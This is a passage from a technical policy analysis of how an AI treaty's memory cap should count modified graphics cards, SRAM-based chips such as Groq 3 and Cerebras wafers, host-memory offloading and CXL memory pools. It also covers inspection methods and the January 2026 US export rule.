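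The treaty should therefore count the memory installed on each device. Checking this requires access to the device, so the treaty also needs a rule for cards that nobody has inspected. One option is to presume that each card has the largest capacity known for its model, and let the owner prove otherwise. An RTX 4090 would then count as 48 GB, and 27 of them would exceed the limit. An owner of 27 ordinary cards, which actually have 648 GB in total, would have to register or invite an inspector. This burden would fall on few people, and one inspection could remove it.

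### What an inspector can check

The quickest check is to read the card's reported capacity. This will often be enough, because an owner can use the extra memory only if software recognises it. For example, a common diagnostic program showed 22 GB for the upgraded RTX 2080 Ti.

An owner trying to deceive an inspector can change the reported memory figure. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Inspectors can avoid that by connecting the card to their own computer, but they still have to trust the card's firmware.

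Some newer NVIDIA chips can produce a signed report on their firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a mismatch with the expected values shows that the chip is not in its expected state. The report doesn't count memory chips, however, and the RTX 4090 can't produce one. The YouTuber in the teardown also says that tools stolen from NVIDIA let people change a card's memory settings without breaking its firmware's digital signatures.

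A stronger test fills the memory with random data and reads it back to check that the reported capacity exists. A card that misreports its capacity could still pass by storing some of the data in the host computer's memory. Monfared and colleagues therefore time a calculation that has to read the data, which would take longer if some of it were stored outside the card.

But this test establishes only the minimum amount of memory on a card. If altered firmware hides half of the chips, the test fills the visible 24 GB and stops. Under a cap, owners gain by hiding memory, not by overstating it, so the test is weakest against the more likely kind of cheating. Hiding memory is plausible because repairers already have tools that switch off parts of it.

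To find hidden memory, an inspector has to remove the cooler, count the chips and read their part numbers. Twenty-four chips of 2 GB make 48 GB, whatever the firmware reports. On a card like the RTX 2080 Ti, denser chips occupy the original positions, so the chip count stays the same and the inspector has to rely on part numbers, which someone could falsify. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a counterfeit card with a plastic processor, production dates in 2030 and no working memory. The inspector could send a few chips from suspicious cards to a laboratory.

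Opening every card at a large site would take too long, so inspectors would have to rely on a sample. If a fraction p of the cards is altered and the inspector opens n at random, the chance of missing all the altered ones is about

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of 30 opened cards has a 4% chance of including no altered card if one card in ten is altered, and a 74% chance if one in a hundred is. But doubling the memory of one card in a hundred raises the site's total by only 1%. An owner has to alter a large share of the cards to gain much, and a small sample will then almost certainly include an altered one. At the site with 47 altered cards, opening any one of them would be enough to reveal the change.

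### What the US laboratory test would miss

The January 2026 US export rule has a useful model for sampling. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a laboratory to review every shipment before export, and the laboratory chooses the sample, so the exporter can't pick only unaltered chips. The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and the bureau can revoke its qualification at any time. The laboratory must confirm that the chips' specifications are "at or below" those in the application. A cap likewise needs a test that a card has no more memory than declared, since having less does no harm.

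Under the rule as written, the laboratory would still pass an RTX 4090 with doubled memory as unchanged. It checks processing performance, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and copackaged DRAM capacity. Doubling the memory changes none of these, because the card's GDDR isn't copackaged. To detect the change, a treaty would have to add total DRAM capacity to the list.

A treaty would also have to require testing where the cards are used, because workshops can alter cards after export, and a card built from salvaged parts may never pass through a licensed shipment. Inspectors would need to seal the coolers after testing and test again when an owner breaks a seal for repairs. The US rule requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and do its testing there. Other governments are unlikely to accept that for their own data centres, so a treaty would need joint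 teams or laboratories that all parties approve.

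## Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Nobody can add SRAM to a chip after it leaves the factory, so a register of model names gives the right total for machines that run AI models from SRAM, though it can badly undercount the memory on rebuilt graphics cards. But the SRAM total is tiny. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has 128 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU, yet it produced the fastest result that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has recorded for one 31-billion-parameter model. A drafter has to decide whether a gigabyte of SRAM should count for more than a gigabyte of other memory, or whether the compute limit already covers these machines.

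### How a model runs from SRAM

A GPU keeps the model's weights in HBM and fetches them for each token. A Groq 3 chip keeps its share of the weights in SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits and reads them at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU's HBM. The chip has half a gigabyte of SRAM, about double the 230 MB of the first Groq chip, according to *Nvidia Inference* (2026), but that holds only a small fraction of a large model.

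Software therefore splits the model, for example by giving each group of chips a few layers. The data for a token passes through one group and then moves over direct links to the next. NVIDIA explains that a compiler decides in advance where each piece of data is stored and when it moves, so that hundreds of chips can work as one processor.

Cerebras needs fewer pieces because each wafer holds 44 GB. It keeps each expert of a mixture-of-experts model on a single wafer and arranges the wafers in a pipeline, according to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, an analysis by Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Sending data between wafers takes two or three microseconds, which is too slow for splitting an expert across them. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to handle a million tokens of text. Serving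 256 requests at once takes about 40 wafers, which cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt.

Much of that expense comes from the KV cache, which competes with the weights for SRAM, so makers now pair SRAM machines with HBM machines. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which reads most of the weights. In NVIDIA's design, Rubin GPUs process the prompt, store the cache and compute attention. They pass the intermediate result to the Groq chips, which compute the feed-forward part and send their result back. The chips repeat this exchange in every layer for every token.

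A site that follows this design has a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, whose 20.7 TB of HBM alone exceeds MIRI's memory limit. How a treaty counts SRAM therefore matters only for sites that use SRAM machines without HBM ones.

Some products also have their own DRAM. The start-up d-Matrix's Corsair card has 2 GB of SRAM and up to 256 GB of LPDDR5. An owner could run a 70-billion-parameter model slowly from the LPDDR5 of one card, or quickly from the SRAM of 35 cards. A limit on DRAM works reasonably well for Corsair, because six cards with the full 256 GB have more than 1,280 GB between them. The Groq rack has 12 TB of DDR5, but the Groq chips reach it through other chips, so it is less clear whether that memory counts.

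### Who uses these machines in 2026

NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in late 2025 for $17 billion, according to *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, a Reuters report in The Standard. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) explains that most of Groq's engineers moved to NVIDIA, which buys the current chips from Groq and is developing its own. NVIDIA announced the Groq 3 in March 2026 and the production version of the rack in August. StorageReview names Nebius as the first cloud company to deploy it.

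Cerebras has a longer list of customers. OpenAI signed a contract worth more than $10 billion in January. In August, OpenAI launched an "Ultrafast" mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times faster on Cerebras wafers, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Microsoft signed a deal with Cerebras in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

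Cerebras is also pairing its wafers with other companies' hardware. It announced a partnership with AMD in July (Shilov 2026, *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*) and one with NVIDIA on 1 December. Under the NVIDIA partnership, racks of GPUs process prompts and Cerebras's CS-3 systems generate tokens.

The business of selling these chips is still small. The Next Web reports that Cerebras expected revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026, about a fortieth of the value of the Chinese companies' first orders for RTX PRO 5500 cards. But Cerebras had $25.4 billion of contracted work to deliver, so anyone drafting a treaty now should expect many more of these machines.

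Claims about the speed of these chips need some care. StorageReview notes that the Groq rack's record of 3,401 tokens per second came from a private test service, while its rivals were public services with paying customers. ServeTheHome thinks the nearest rival was a Cerebras CS-3. Cerebras's claim that its new CS-4 is "up to 30 times" as fast as GPUs is based on one model and a comparison with unnamed GPU systems. Xie and colleagues still find it plausible, and expect each user of a frontier model to get about 4,000 tokens per second on a CS-4, 2,000 on a CS-3 and realistically 100 on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

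### Counting the machines that hold a 70-billion-parameter model

With one byte per weight, the model takes up 70 GB. That requires

70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 Groq 3 chips, or 70 ÷ 44 ≈ 1.6, so two Cerebras wafers.

The production version of the Groq rack has sixteen chips per tray, so an owner would need nine trays, or 144 chips. Those chips would have only 2 GB left for the KV cache, while the two wafers would have 18 GB, enough for about 55,000 tokens.

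The compute count needs more work because the makers publish speeds on different terms. NVIDIA gives the Groq chip's speed as 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, while an H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits, so the fair comparison is

1,200 ÷ (2 × 989) ≈ 0.61 H100-equivalents per chip.

Cerebras advertises 250 quadrillion sparse 16-bit operations per second for the WSE-3 Turbo, the wafer in the CS-4. The Next Web gives the dense figure as 25 quadrillion, or about 25 H100-equivalents. The original WSE-3 in the CS-3 runs at half the Turbo's speed, or about 12.6 H100-equivalents.

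| Machine that holds the model | DRAM in the package | DRAM including memory reached over a link | SRAM | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 Groq 3 chips | 0 | Up to 6,912 GB | 72 GB | 87 |
| Two WSE-3 wafers (CS-3) | 0 | Whatever the owner attaches | 88 GB | 25 |
| Two WSE-3 Turbo wafers (CS-4) | 0 | Whatever the owner attaches | 88 GB | 51 |
| One Rubin GPU | 288 GB | Up to 1,038 GB | Small caches | 4 |

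An inspector who counted only DRAM in the package would record zero for all three SRAM machines. Adding the SRAM would raise the count to 88 GB at most, about 7% of the 1,280 GB limit. But all three machines exceed the compute limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the Groq chips by a factor of more than five. The Rubin GPU could run the same model and stay within both limits. So the draft is already stricter on SRAM machines than on HBM machines that hold a model of the same size.

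The gap persists for larger models. Xie and colleagues estimate 20 wafers for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These have 880 GB of SRAM, below the 1,280 GB memory limit, but amount to about 500 H100-equivalents if they are WSE-3 Turbos. An owner could install ten full Groq racks, with about 1,600 H100-equivalents, before their SRAM reached the limit.

### Dense speed, sparse speed and clock speed

Only dense speed gives a fair count of how many H100s equal one Cerebras WSE-3 wafer, because skipping zeros speeds up an H100 at most twofold and the wafer tenfold. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* equates one WSE-3 to about 62 H100s in its headline, a figure that comes from dividing the wafer's sparse speed by the H100's sparse speed. The previous wafer, the WSE-2, had the same tenfold gap between dense and sparse speed. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives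 Into WSE Architecture*, gives 7.5 quadrillion operations per second for it, and ServeTheHome lists 75 quadrillion with sparsity.

The choice decides whether the owner of a single CS-3 has to register, since the machine would be far above the limit at 62 H100-equivalents but is below it at 12.6. MIRI's draft counts non-sparse operations, so the owner would not have to register. That machine could hold the 70-billion-parameter model with its weights stored in four bits each, leaving 9 GB for the KV cache. This is a modest gap in a cap on running models, since fifteen H100s also stay within the limit and can hold a model many times larger.

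The WSE-3 Turbo is a WSE-3 with a faster clock, so the same silicon can be below the compute limit in one system and above it in another. The owner of a CS-3 can't raise the clock speed just by changing a setting, because the faster wafer needs a new power supply and cooling system. The change would also show up on an electricity meter. Xie and colleagues put a CS-3 at 23 kilowatts and a rack of three faster wafers at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or more than 40 kilowatts per wafer. A treaty should record the installed system's clock speed as well as the wafer's name.

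### Three ways to treat SRAM

A drafter could exclude SRAM from the memory cap and rely on the compute limit, multiply SRAM capacity by some factor when counting it, or limit bandwidth regardless of memory type. Ordinary processors are a good test of all three options because they also contain SRAM. An H100 has 0.05 GB, according to Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI*, and AMD's Venice CPU has up to 1 GB.

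A cap can cover SRAM through the compute limit alone because these chips have so little memory for their speed. The WSE-3 has 3.5 GB of SRAM per H100-equivalent, the WSE-3 Turbo has 1.7 GB and the Groq 3 has 0.8 GB. Chips with 80 GB per H100-equivalent would reach MIRI's memory and compute limits at the same time, so a chip would need more than twenty times the WSE-3's ratio for its SRAM to reach the memory limit first.

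The ratio is also falling. The WSE-2 had 5.3 GB per H100-equivalent, and Cerebras has since added 10% more SRAM and more than tripled the arithmetic speed. A company could raise the ratio by designing a chip with a lot of SRAM and few arithmetic circuits, but SRAM is an expensive way to store a model. A 46,225 mm² wafer holds 44 GB, or about 1 MB per mm². A 24 GB stack of HBM3E holds more than 200 times as much per mm².

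This option suits the way companies make SRAM. Samsung makes the Groq 3, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, and TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers. In both cases the SRAM is part of the processor, so inspectors who count the processors also count the memory.

Under this rule, an ordinary processor's caches add nothing to its count, but its arithmetic speed might. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that US export limits based on speed already covered some server CPUs. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by counting only AI chips.

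The purpose of a cap on training gives no basis for counting SRAM at a multiple of its capacity, because a gigabyte of SRAM holds no more training state than a gigabyte of HBM. To exceed 1,280 GB, the two-wafer machine would need a multiple of 15, the 144 Groq chips would need 18, and a single CS-3 would need 30. A multiple based on bandwidth per gigabyte would be in the thousands.

The multiple also causes trouble for ordinary chips. At a factor of 30, sixteen H100s would count as

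16 × (80 + 30 × 0.05) = 1,304 GB,

so the cluster that defines the limit would exceed it. This happens even if SRAM counts only once, because the limit is exactly 16 × 80 GB and the caches add another 0.8 GB. A Venice CPU would count as 30 GB for its cache, and 43 of them, perhaps a rack or two of ordinary servers, would exceed the limit without any AI chip on the site.

A minimum size wouldn't separate the two groups, because the CPU has twice as much SRAM as the Groq chip. How the processor uses the memory is a better guide. A CPU's cache holds temporary copies of data from a larger memory, and the hardware controls what is kept there. NVIDIA describes the Groq chip's SRAM as its "primary working storage", which the compiler fills directly. A treaty could count only SRAM that software manages, but GPUs also have some of that, in small scratchpads beside their arithmetic circuits.

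**Limiting bandwidth from any memory** would cover SRAM machines most reliably, but it would be far too strict. Sixteen H100s have about 54 TB/s of HBM bandwidth. If that were the limit, a single Groq 3 chip would have nearly three times the allowed bandwidth, even though its half gigabyte of SRAM can't hold a useful language model.

Caches are an even bigger problem. Suppose a server CPU has 256 cores, and each can read 32 bytes from its cache per clock cycle at 3 GHz. Its total cache bandwidth would be 256 × 32 × 3 billion ≈ 24.6 TB/s, more than the HBM bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. Two ordinary servers with two such CPUs each would exceed the limit.

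Counting bandwidth also overstates how much text an SRAM machine can produce. A Groq rack has 40,000 TB/s of bandwidth, as much as about 2,100 Rubins. ServeTheHome reports that a rack can generate 11,000 tokens per second with the 31-billion-parameter model. At one byte per weight, a Rubin's HBM could deliver all of that model's weights about 620 times a second, so 18 Rubins could in theory match the rack even if each served only one user. By compute, the rack counts as 159 H100-equivalents, or about 39 Rubins. If 11,000 tokens per second is close to the rack's total output, the compute count is too high by a factor of two and the bandwidth count by a factor of more than 100.

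The table applies the three options to the same machines. The second option uses a factor of 30, and the third sets the limit at the HBM bandwidth of sixteen H100s.

| Machines | SRAM left to the compute limit | SRAM counted 30 times | Bandwidth from any memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s | Exempt, exactly at both limits | 1,304 GB: register | Register, because of the caches |
| One Groq 3 chip | Exempt (0.6) | 15 GB: exempt | 150 TB/s: register |
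| 144 Groq 3 chips | Register (87) | 2,160 GB: register | Register |
| One CS-3 | Exempt (12.6) | 1,320 GB: register | 21,000 TB/s: register |
| Two servers with four Venice CPUs in total | Exempt | 120 GB: exempt | About 105 TB/s: register |

A single CS-3 is the only serious machine that the first option misses and the others cover. Governments that wanted to limit running models and worried about the CS-3 could name wafer-scale processors in the treaty or set the compute limit for running models at 12 H100-equivalents. Either would be simpler than a formula that also has to account for every chip's cache.

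A government might care less about how much text a site produces than about how quickly a single AI agent can work. An SRAM machine is exceptionally fast for a single user, but you can't tell this from its compute or memory capacity. A rule limiting speed per user would do better to set the limit in tokens per second on a standard model, which an inspector can measure, than to add up memory bandwidth.

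### What existing limits on DRAM bandwidth would miss

The January 2026 US export rule limits DRAM bandwidth but leaves out SRAM. A Groq 3 chip has 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, 23 times the rule's limit of 6,500 GB/s, and none of it counts. The chip's total processing performance is 9,600 (1,200 × 8), less than half of the 21,000 allowed.

In August 2026 The Information reported that NVIDIA planned to ship a version of the Groq 3 to China by the end of the year, without changing the silicon because the chip already complied with US rules. NVIDIA denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, saying it had no such sales and no special version planned. It is also unclear whether the chip could qualify for the more lenient review. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited that review to chips already on sale in the United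 States in January, two months before NVIDIA announced the Groq 3.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would cover the Groq 3 in another way, through its threshold for interconnect bandwidth. Because the model is spread over so many chips, each needs very fast links, and NVIDIA lists 2,500 GB/s per chip, more than twice the threshold. A Cerebras wafer does far more of the work internally and has only 300 GB/s of outside connections, so neither the interconnect test nor the DRAM test would cover it. Link speed is therefore a poor substitute for counting SRAM or compute.

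### Training on a wafer

NVIDIA sells the Groq 3 only for running models and leaves training to its GPUs. The Groq 3's SRAM would be of little use for training anyway, since a full rack could hold the training state of only 8 billion parameters.

Cerebras's wafers differ in that they have also been used for training. The company now presents the CS-4 as a machine for running models, but its silicon is nearly the same as that of the WSE-3, which Cerebras described in 2024 as "purpose built for training the industry's largest AI models". TechPowerUp lists several models that customers trained on earlier Cerebras systems, including Jais-30B. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model has 480 GB of training state, 12 times the 40 GB of SRAM on a wafer of that generation.

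The rest was outside the wafer. Cerebras can keep the weights in a separate memory unit and stream them through the wafer one layer at a time. It offered units of 1.5 TB, 12 TB and 1,200 TB for the CS-3, and advertised that the system could train models with up to 24 trillion parameters. The training state of a model that size would take up 384 TB, nearly 9,000 times the wafer's capacity.

The external unit therefore matters far more than the SRAM for a cap on training. A CS-3 with the smallest unit could hold the training state of a model with 94 billion parameters, more than the 80 billion that MIRI's memory limit allows, and a CS-3 with the 12 TB unit could hold that of a model with 750 billion. Both machines have 12.6 H100-equivalents, which is within the compute limit. Counting the SRAM, even at ten times its capacity, would add only 440 GB and leave both exempt.

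One such machine, running at half its maximum speed, would take almost four years to fully train an 80-billion-parameter model. But an evader could put one at each of many sites, which the memory limit is meant to make harder. To cover these machines, the limit has to include the external unit. A limit on DRAM alone might not be enough, because the units combine DRAM with flash and Cerebras doesn't disclose how much of each. If more than 220 GB of the 1.5 TB were flash, an inspector who counted only DRAM would find less than 1,280 GB and could not require the site to register.

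## Memory reached over a link: host memory, shared pools and offloading

Cerebras's external unit is one example of offloading, in which software keeps part of a model's data outside the accelerator and moves it in when needed. Most owners don't need a special unit for this, because nearly every AI server already has host memory. A cap that doesn't count host memory may therefore allow much larger models than its limit in gigabytes suggests.

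### How training software uses host memory

Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, introduced the most widely used method. They divided each training step between the two processors as follows:

1. The GPU runs a batch of text through the model, using 16-bit weights in its own memory.
2. It works backwards through the layers to compute the gradients, and sends them to host memory as they become ready.
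3. The CPU uses the gradients to update the weights. The 32-bit copy of the weights, the momentum and the variance all stay in host memory.
4. The CPU sends the new 16-bit weights back to the GPU.

This division works because the update needs little arithmetic. The GPU's work grows with the number of tokens in the batch, while the CPU does the same amount of work per parameter for any batch size. Only four bytes per parameter cross the link in each step, two for the gradient and two for the new weight.

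### From 80 to 320 billion parameters

Of the 16 bytes per parameter in conventional training, 12 are optimizer state (the 32-bit copy, the momentum and the variance). If the software moves only those to host memory, a site with 1,280 GB of accelerator memory can train a model with

1,280 ÷ 4 = 320 billion parameters,

compared with 80 billion without offloading. Neither figure leaves room for activations. ZeRO-Offload also moves the gradients, and newer software moves the weights too.

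| What stays in accelerator memory | Bytes per parameter | Largest model in 1,280 GB | Host memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16 | 80 billion | None |
| Weights and gradients | 4 | 320 billion | 3,840 GB |
| Weights only | 2 | 640 billion | 8,960 GB |
| Only the layers in use | Close to 0 | Depends on host memory | 12 to 16 bytes per parameter |

To reach these figures, the software also has to split the weights among the accelerators. ZeRO-Offload alone doesn't do this, so each GPU needs room for a full copy of the 16-bit weights. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperOffload* that ZeRO-Offload could train no more than 20 billion parameters even on 16 GPUs. Their own software splits the weights and trained 200 billion on the same machines, 4.5 times as many as ZeRO could train when it split everything but kept it all in GPU memory. The measured gain is close to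 the calculated factor of four, although activations and buffers made both models smaller than the calculation would suggest.

### What the experiments achieved

For each machine, the table shows the models it trained and the largest model whose full training state would fit in its GPU memory at 16 bytes per parameter.

| Software | Machine | Fits in GPU memory | Trained with offloading | Reported speed |
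|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | One V100, 32 GB | 2 billion | 13 billion | 40 trillion operations per second on a 10-billion-parameter model |
| SuperOffload | One GH200, 96 GB | 6 billion | 25 billion | Up to 67% faster than GPU-only training, on models small enough for both |
| SuperOffload | Sixteen GH200s, 1,536 GB | 96 billion | 200 billion | "High", without a figure in the text |
| MegaTrain | One H200, 141 GB | 9 billion | 120 billion | "High", without a figure in the text |
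| MegaTrain | One A100, 80 GB | 5 billion | 32 billion | 114 trillion, of a possible 312 trillion |
| MegaTrain | One RTX 3090, 24 GB | 1.5 billion | 14 billion | 30 trillion, of a possible 142 trillion |

NVIDIA's GH200 joins a Hopper GPU to a Grace CPU by a very fast link. Surprisingly, offloading made training faster there. Lian and colleagues give two reasons: the CPU updates some weights while the GPU is still computing gradients for others, and the freed GPU memory holds activations that the GPU would otherwise have to discard and recompute. They also trained a 175-billion-parameter model for 80,000 steps on sixteen GH200s, and its error fell as expected.

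*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, keeping the whole training state in host memory and streaming the weights through the GPU one layer at a time. It uses 12 bytes per parameter because it has no separate 32-bit copy of the weights, so 120 billion parameters take up 1,440 GB of the machine's 1.5 TB of host memory. On a GH200, the team increased a model from 28 layers to 180 (43 billion parameters) without setting aside more GPU memory, and the speed fell by only 20%.

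These experiments tested fine-tuning on mathematics problems, not training a model from scratch. At 250 trillion operations per second, about what MegaTrain achieved on a GH200, one chip would need about 80 years to fully train a 72-billion-parameter model. The memory figures also need some caution, because Yuan and colleagues report 104 GB of host memory for a 14-billion-parameter model, but their own formula gives at least 168 GB. A treaty therefore shouldn't depend on an exact number of bytes per parameter.

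### When the link slows training down

Measurements of ZeRO-Offload suggest that offloading wastes much of a GPU's time. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an A100 was busy 63% of the time with ZeRO-Offload and 99% without it. Lian and colleagues found that ZeRO-Offload left a GH200's GPU idle for 40% to 50% of each step.

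Much of that slowdown comes from updating the weights after small batches. In Lian and colleagues' tests, an optimizer widely used for offloading took 0.77 seconds to update 8 billion parameters on the CPU. The GPU, running at half its maximum speed, needs about 0.8 seconds to process 8,000 tokens with a model that size. If it waits for an update after every 8,000 tokens, it is idle about half the time. But developers of large models usually process a million tokens or more between updates.

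Take a site at MIRI's compute limit, with sixteen H100s in two servers, each with two CPUs. The owner trains a 240-billion-parameter model and offloads only the optimizer state. Weights and gradients take up 960 GB of accelerator memory, which leaves 20 GB per chip for activations. The optimizer state takes up 2,880 GB of host memory, or 1,440 GB per server, and Yuan and colleagues list 2 to 4 TB as typical for an H200 machine. For each million tokens:

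- the arithmetic takes 6 × 240 billion × 1 million ÷ (16 × 495 trillion) ≈ 182 seconds
- the transfers take 960 GB ÷ (16 × 64 GB/s) ≈ 0.9 seconds over PCI Express
- the update takes about 5.8 seconds, if each CPU is as fast as the one in Lian and colleagues' test

Offloading therefore makes each step less than 4% longer, even if none of this work overlaps. If ordinary server CPUs took three times as long to do the update, the slowdown would still be only 10%.

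The slowdown becomes severe if the host memory is behind a slow network. At 25 gigabits per second for the whole site, the same transfers would take 307 seconds, and training would take about 2.7 times as long.

Streaming the weights, as MegaTrain does, puts far more traffic on the link, because the weights have to cross it every time the GPU processes a batch. Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, an earlier version of the same approach, state the condition for avoiding a slowdown: moving a layer must take no longer than computing with a neighbouring one. Lian and colleagues express the balance as the share of time that the GPU spends on arithmetic if it can't do both at once. For a forward pass with T tokens, a GPU speed of C operations per second and a link speed of B bytes per second, this becomes

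share of time spent on arithmetic = T ÷ (T + C ÷ B).

Model size cancels out because a larger model needs more data and more arithmetic in the same proportion. The table applies the formula to a GPU as fast as an H100.

| Source of the weights | Speed in each direction | Share with 4,096 tokens | Share with 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive | 14 GB/s | 5% | 48% |
| Host memory over PCI Express 4 | 32 GB/s | 12% | 68% |
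| Host memory over PCI Express 5 | 64 GB/s | 21% | 81% |
| Memory over 16 lanes of CXL 3.1 | 128 GB/s | 35% | 89% |
| Grace memory in a GH200 | 450 GB/s | 65% | 97% |

Above 50%, software can in principle hide the transfers entirely by fetching one layer while the GPU works on another. When Yuan and colleagues turned this overlap off in MegaTrain, its speed fell by 31%. Even an ordinary link is fast enough when batches are large. MegaTrain used more than 70,000 tokens per batch on a workstation card with a 32 GB/s link.

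A single site's sixteen H100s would still take almost 28 years to train the 240-billion-parameter model fully. But the memory limit is meant to stop many small sites from training a large model together, and sixty such sites would have enough computing power to finish in about half a year. Yuan and colleagues price host memory at $5 to $12 per gigabyte, so the 2,880 GB would cost each site at most $35,000, compared with around $500,000 for its H100s. The sites would still have to exchange their changes to the weights, and sending 480 GB of 16-bit weights over a gigabit line without compression takes more than an hour. A limit that counts only accelerator memory does little to keep the model small beyond forcing the sites to make these exchanges.

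### Running a model from host memory

Link speed matters much more for running models, because the server may need gigabytes of weights for a single token. In a mixture-of-experts model, software can keep the weights that every token uses in accelerator memory and the experts in host memory. At each layer, the model selects a few experts for the next token, and the server copies their weights to the accelerator.

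Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter example from earlier, reads about 35 GB of weights per token. If nearly all of that comes from host memory, PCI Express 5 allows about 2 tokens per second for one user and a GH200's link about 13. Serving several users together helps less than it does with a conventional model, because their tokens often need different experts. The server can instead send the intermediate result, which is much smaller than the weights, to the CPU and run the experts there. The speed of the host memory then sets the limit, so a cap that counted only what crosses the link would miss this method.

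Offloading the KV cache is easier because the server doesn't need a user's cache while they are idle. It can copy the cache to host memory when the user pauses and reload it when they return. The 33 GB cache of a 100,000-token conversation takes about half a second to reload over PCI Express 5 and about 2.4 seconds from a fast flash drive. Recomputing it with a 70-billion-parameter model would take an H100 at least 28 seconds at half its maximum speed. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares reloading with recomputing for up to four million tokens of text.

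Host memory thus lets a site keep many more conversations open, but it doesn't raise the maximum speed of those in progress.

### Shared pools of memory

A memory pool is DRAM that several servers can use, and software sets how much each one gets. The servers reach it through CXL switches, an ordinary network or a vendor's own links.

Much of the AI research on CXL pools is about running models. *Beluga* (2025) connects a GPU cluster to a shared pool through a CXL 2.0 switch and stores KV caches there. It served up to 4.79 times as much text as Mooncake, a system that reaches its pool over a network. This shows that CXL can be a better way to reach a pool than a network, but it doesn't show that a pool can replace HBM. *Scalable Processing-Near-Memory for 1M-Token LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which moving KV caches to CXL memory cut GPU use by up to 87% without increasing delays.

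Pools can also hold part of the model itself. In the Engram design, a language model looks up some of its parameters in a large table, reading only a few entries at a time. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) reports nearly the same overall speed with the table in a CXL pool as in local DRAM.

Delay matters for small lookups like these but hardly at all for streaming weights. Moving a one-gigabyte layer over PCI Express 5 takes about 16 milliseconds, so a delay of several microseconds would make no noticeable difference. The work on processing near memory also cites a CXL controller with a delay below 100 nanoseconds. The pool's capacity could be 1 TB or 100 TB at the same link speed.

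Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a production system, pools memory by joining 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 CPUs in one network, so that any processor can use memory attached to any other. Yao and colleagues tested offloaded training on up to eight of its accelerators. Their software sent some data through other accelerators whose links had spare capacity, and each training step took up to 20.7% less time than with DeepSpeed, the standard package that includes ZeRO-Offload. The extra routes shortened steps by at most 4.0% compared with the same software without them, so most of the gain came from better scheduling.

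Some CXL memory devices have their own arithmetic circuits and can run a language model without a GPU. If the treaty didn't treat these devices as accelerators, a site full of them might count as having no accelerator memory.

### Grace and Vera: CPU memory on a fast link

The case for counting CPU memory is strongest for NVIDIA products that combine a CPU and a GPU. A GH200 has 96 GB of HBM on its GPU and up to 480 GB of LPDDR on its CPU. The GPU can read the CPU's memory at about 450 GB/s, which is faster than the 408 GB/s of the LPDDR on Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo card. If a treaty counts the Huawei card's memory, there is no technical reason to exempt the GH200's CPU memory.

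These machines are also common. According to Lian and colleagues, the Swiss supercomputer Alps has more than 2,000 GH200 nodes, Britain's Isambard-AI was due to have more than 5,000, and Amazon and Microsoft rent them out.

A site with thirteen GH200s has 13 H100-equivalents and 1,248 GB of HBM, which is within both of MIRI's limits if the cap doesn't count CPU memory. Sixteen GH200s have been used to train a 200-billion-parameter model. At the same ratio, thirteen could train a model with about 160 billion parameters, twice what the memory limit is meant to allow.

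One Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs has a similar advantage. Its 576 GB of HBM could hold the training state of a model with 36 billion parameters. Moving the optimizer state to the CPU's 1,500 GB of memory raises the maximum to 1,500 ÷ 12 = 125 billion parameters, with the weights and gradients taking up 500 GB of the HBM. The machine has only about 8 H100-equivalents, so the compute limit doesn't cover it either.

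### How the January 2026 rule treats linked memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule has two notes on how to count DRAM bandwidth when a chip reaches the memory through another chip. Note 1.a leaves remotely accessed DRAM out of "total DRAM bandwidth" only if its bandwidth is already counted in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". Under note 1.b, any other bandwidth between the chip and DRAM counts as DRAM bandwidth, wherever the memory is and however the chip reaches it.

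A chipmaker therefore can't keep bandwidth out of the application by moving memory behind a link. But the rule requires exporters to report interconnect bandwidth without limiting it, so a designer could still get under the memory bandwidth limit by shifting bandwidth to the interconnect. The notes would work better in a law like the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act, which also limits interconnect bandwidth and the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth.

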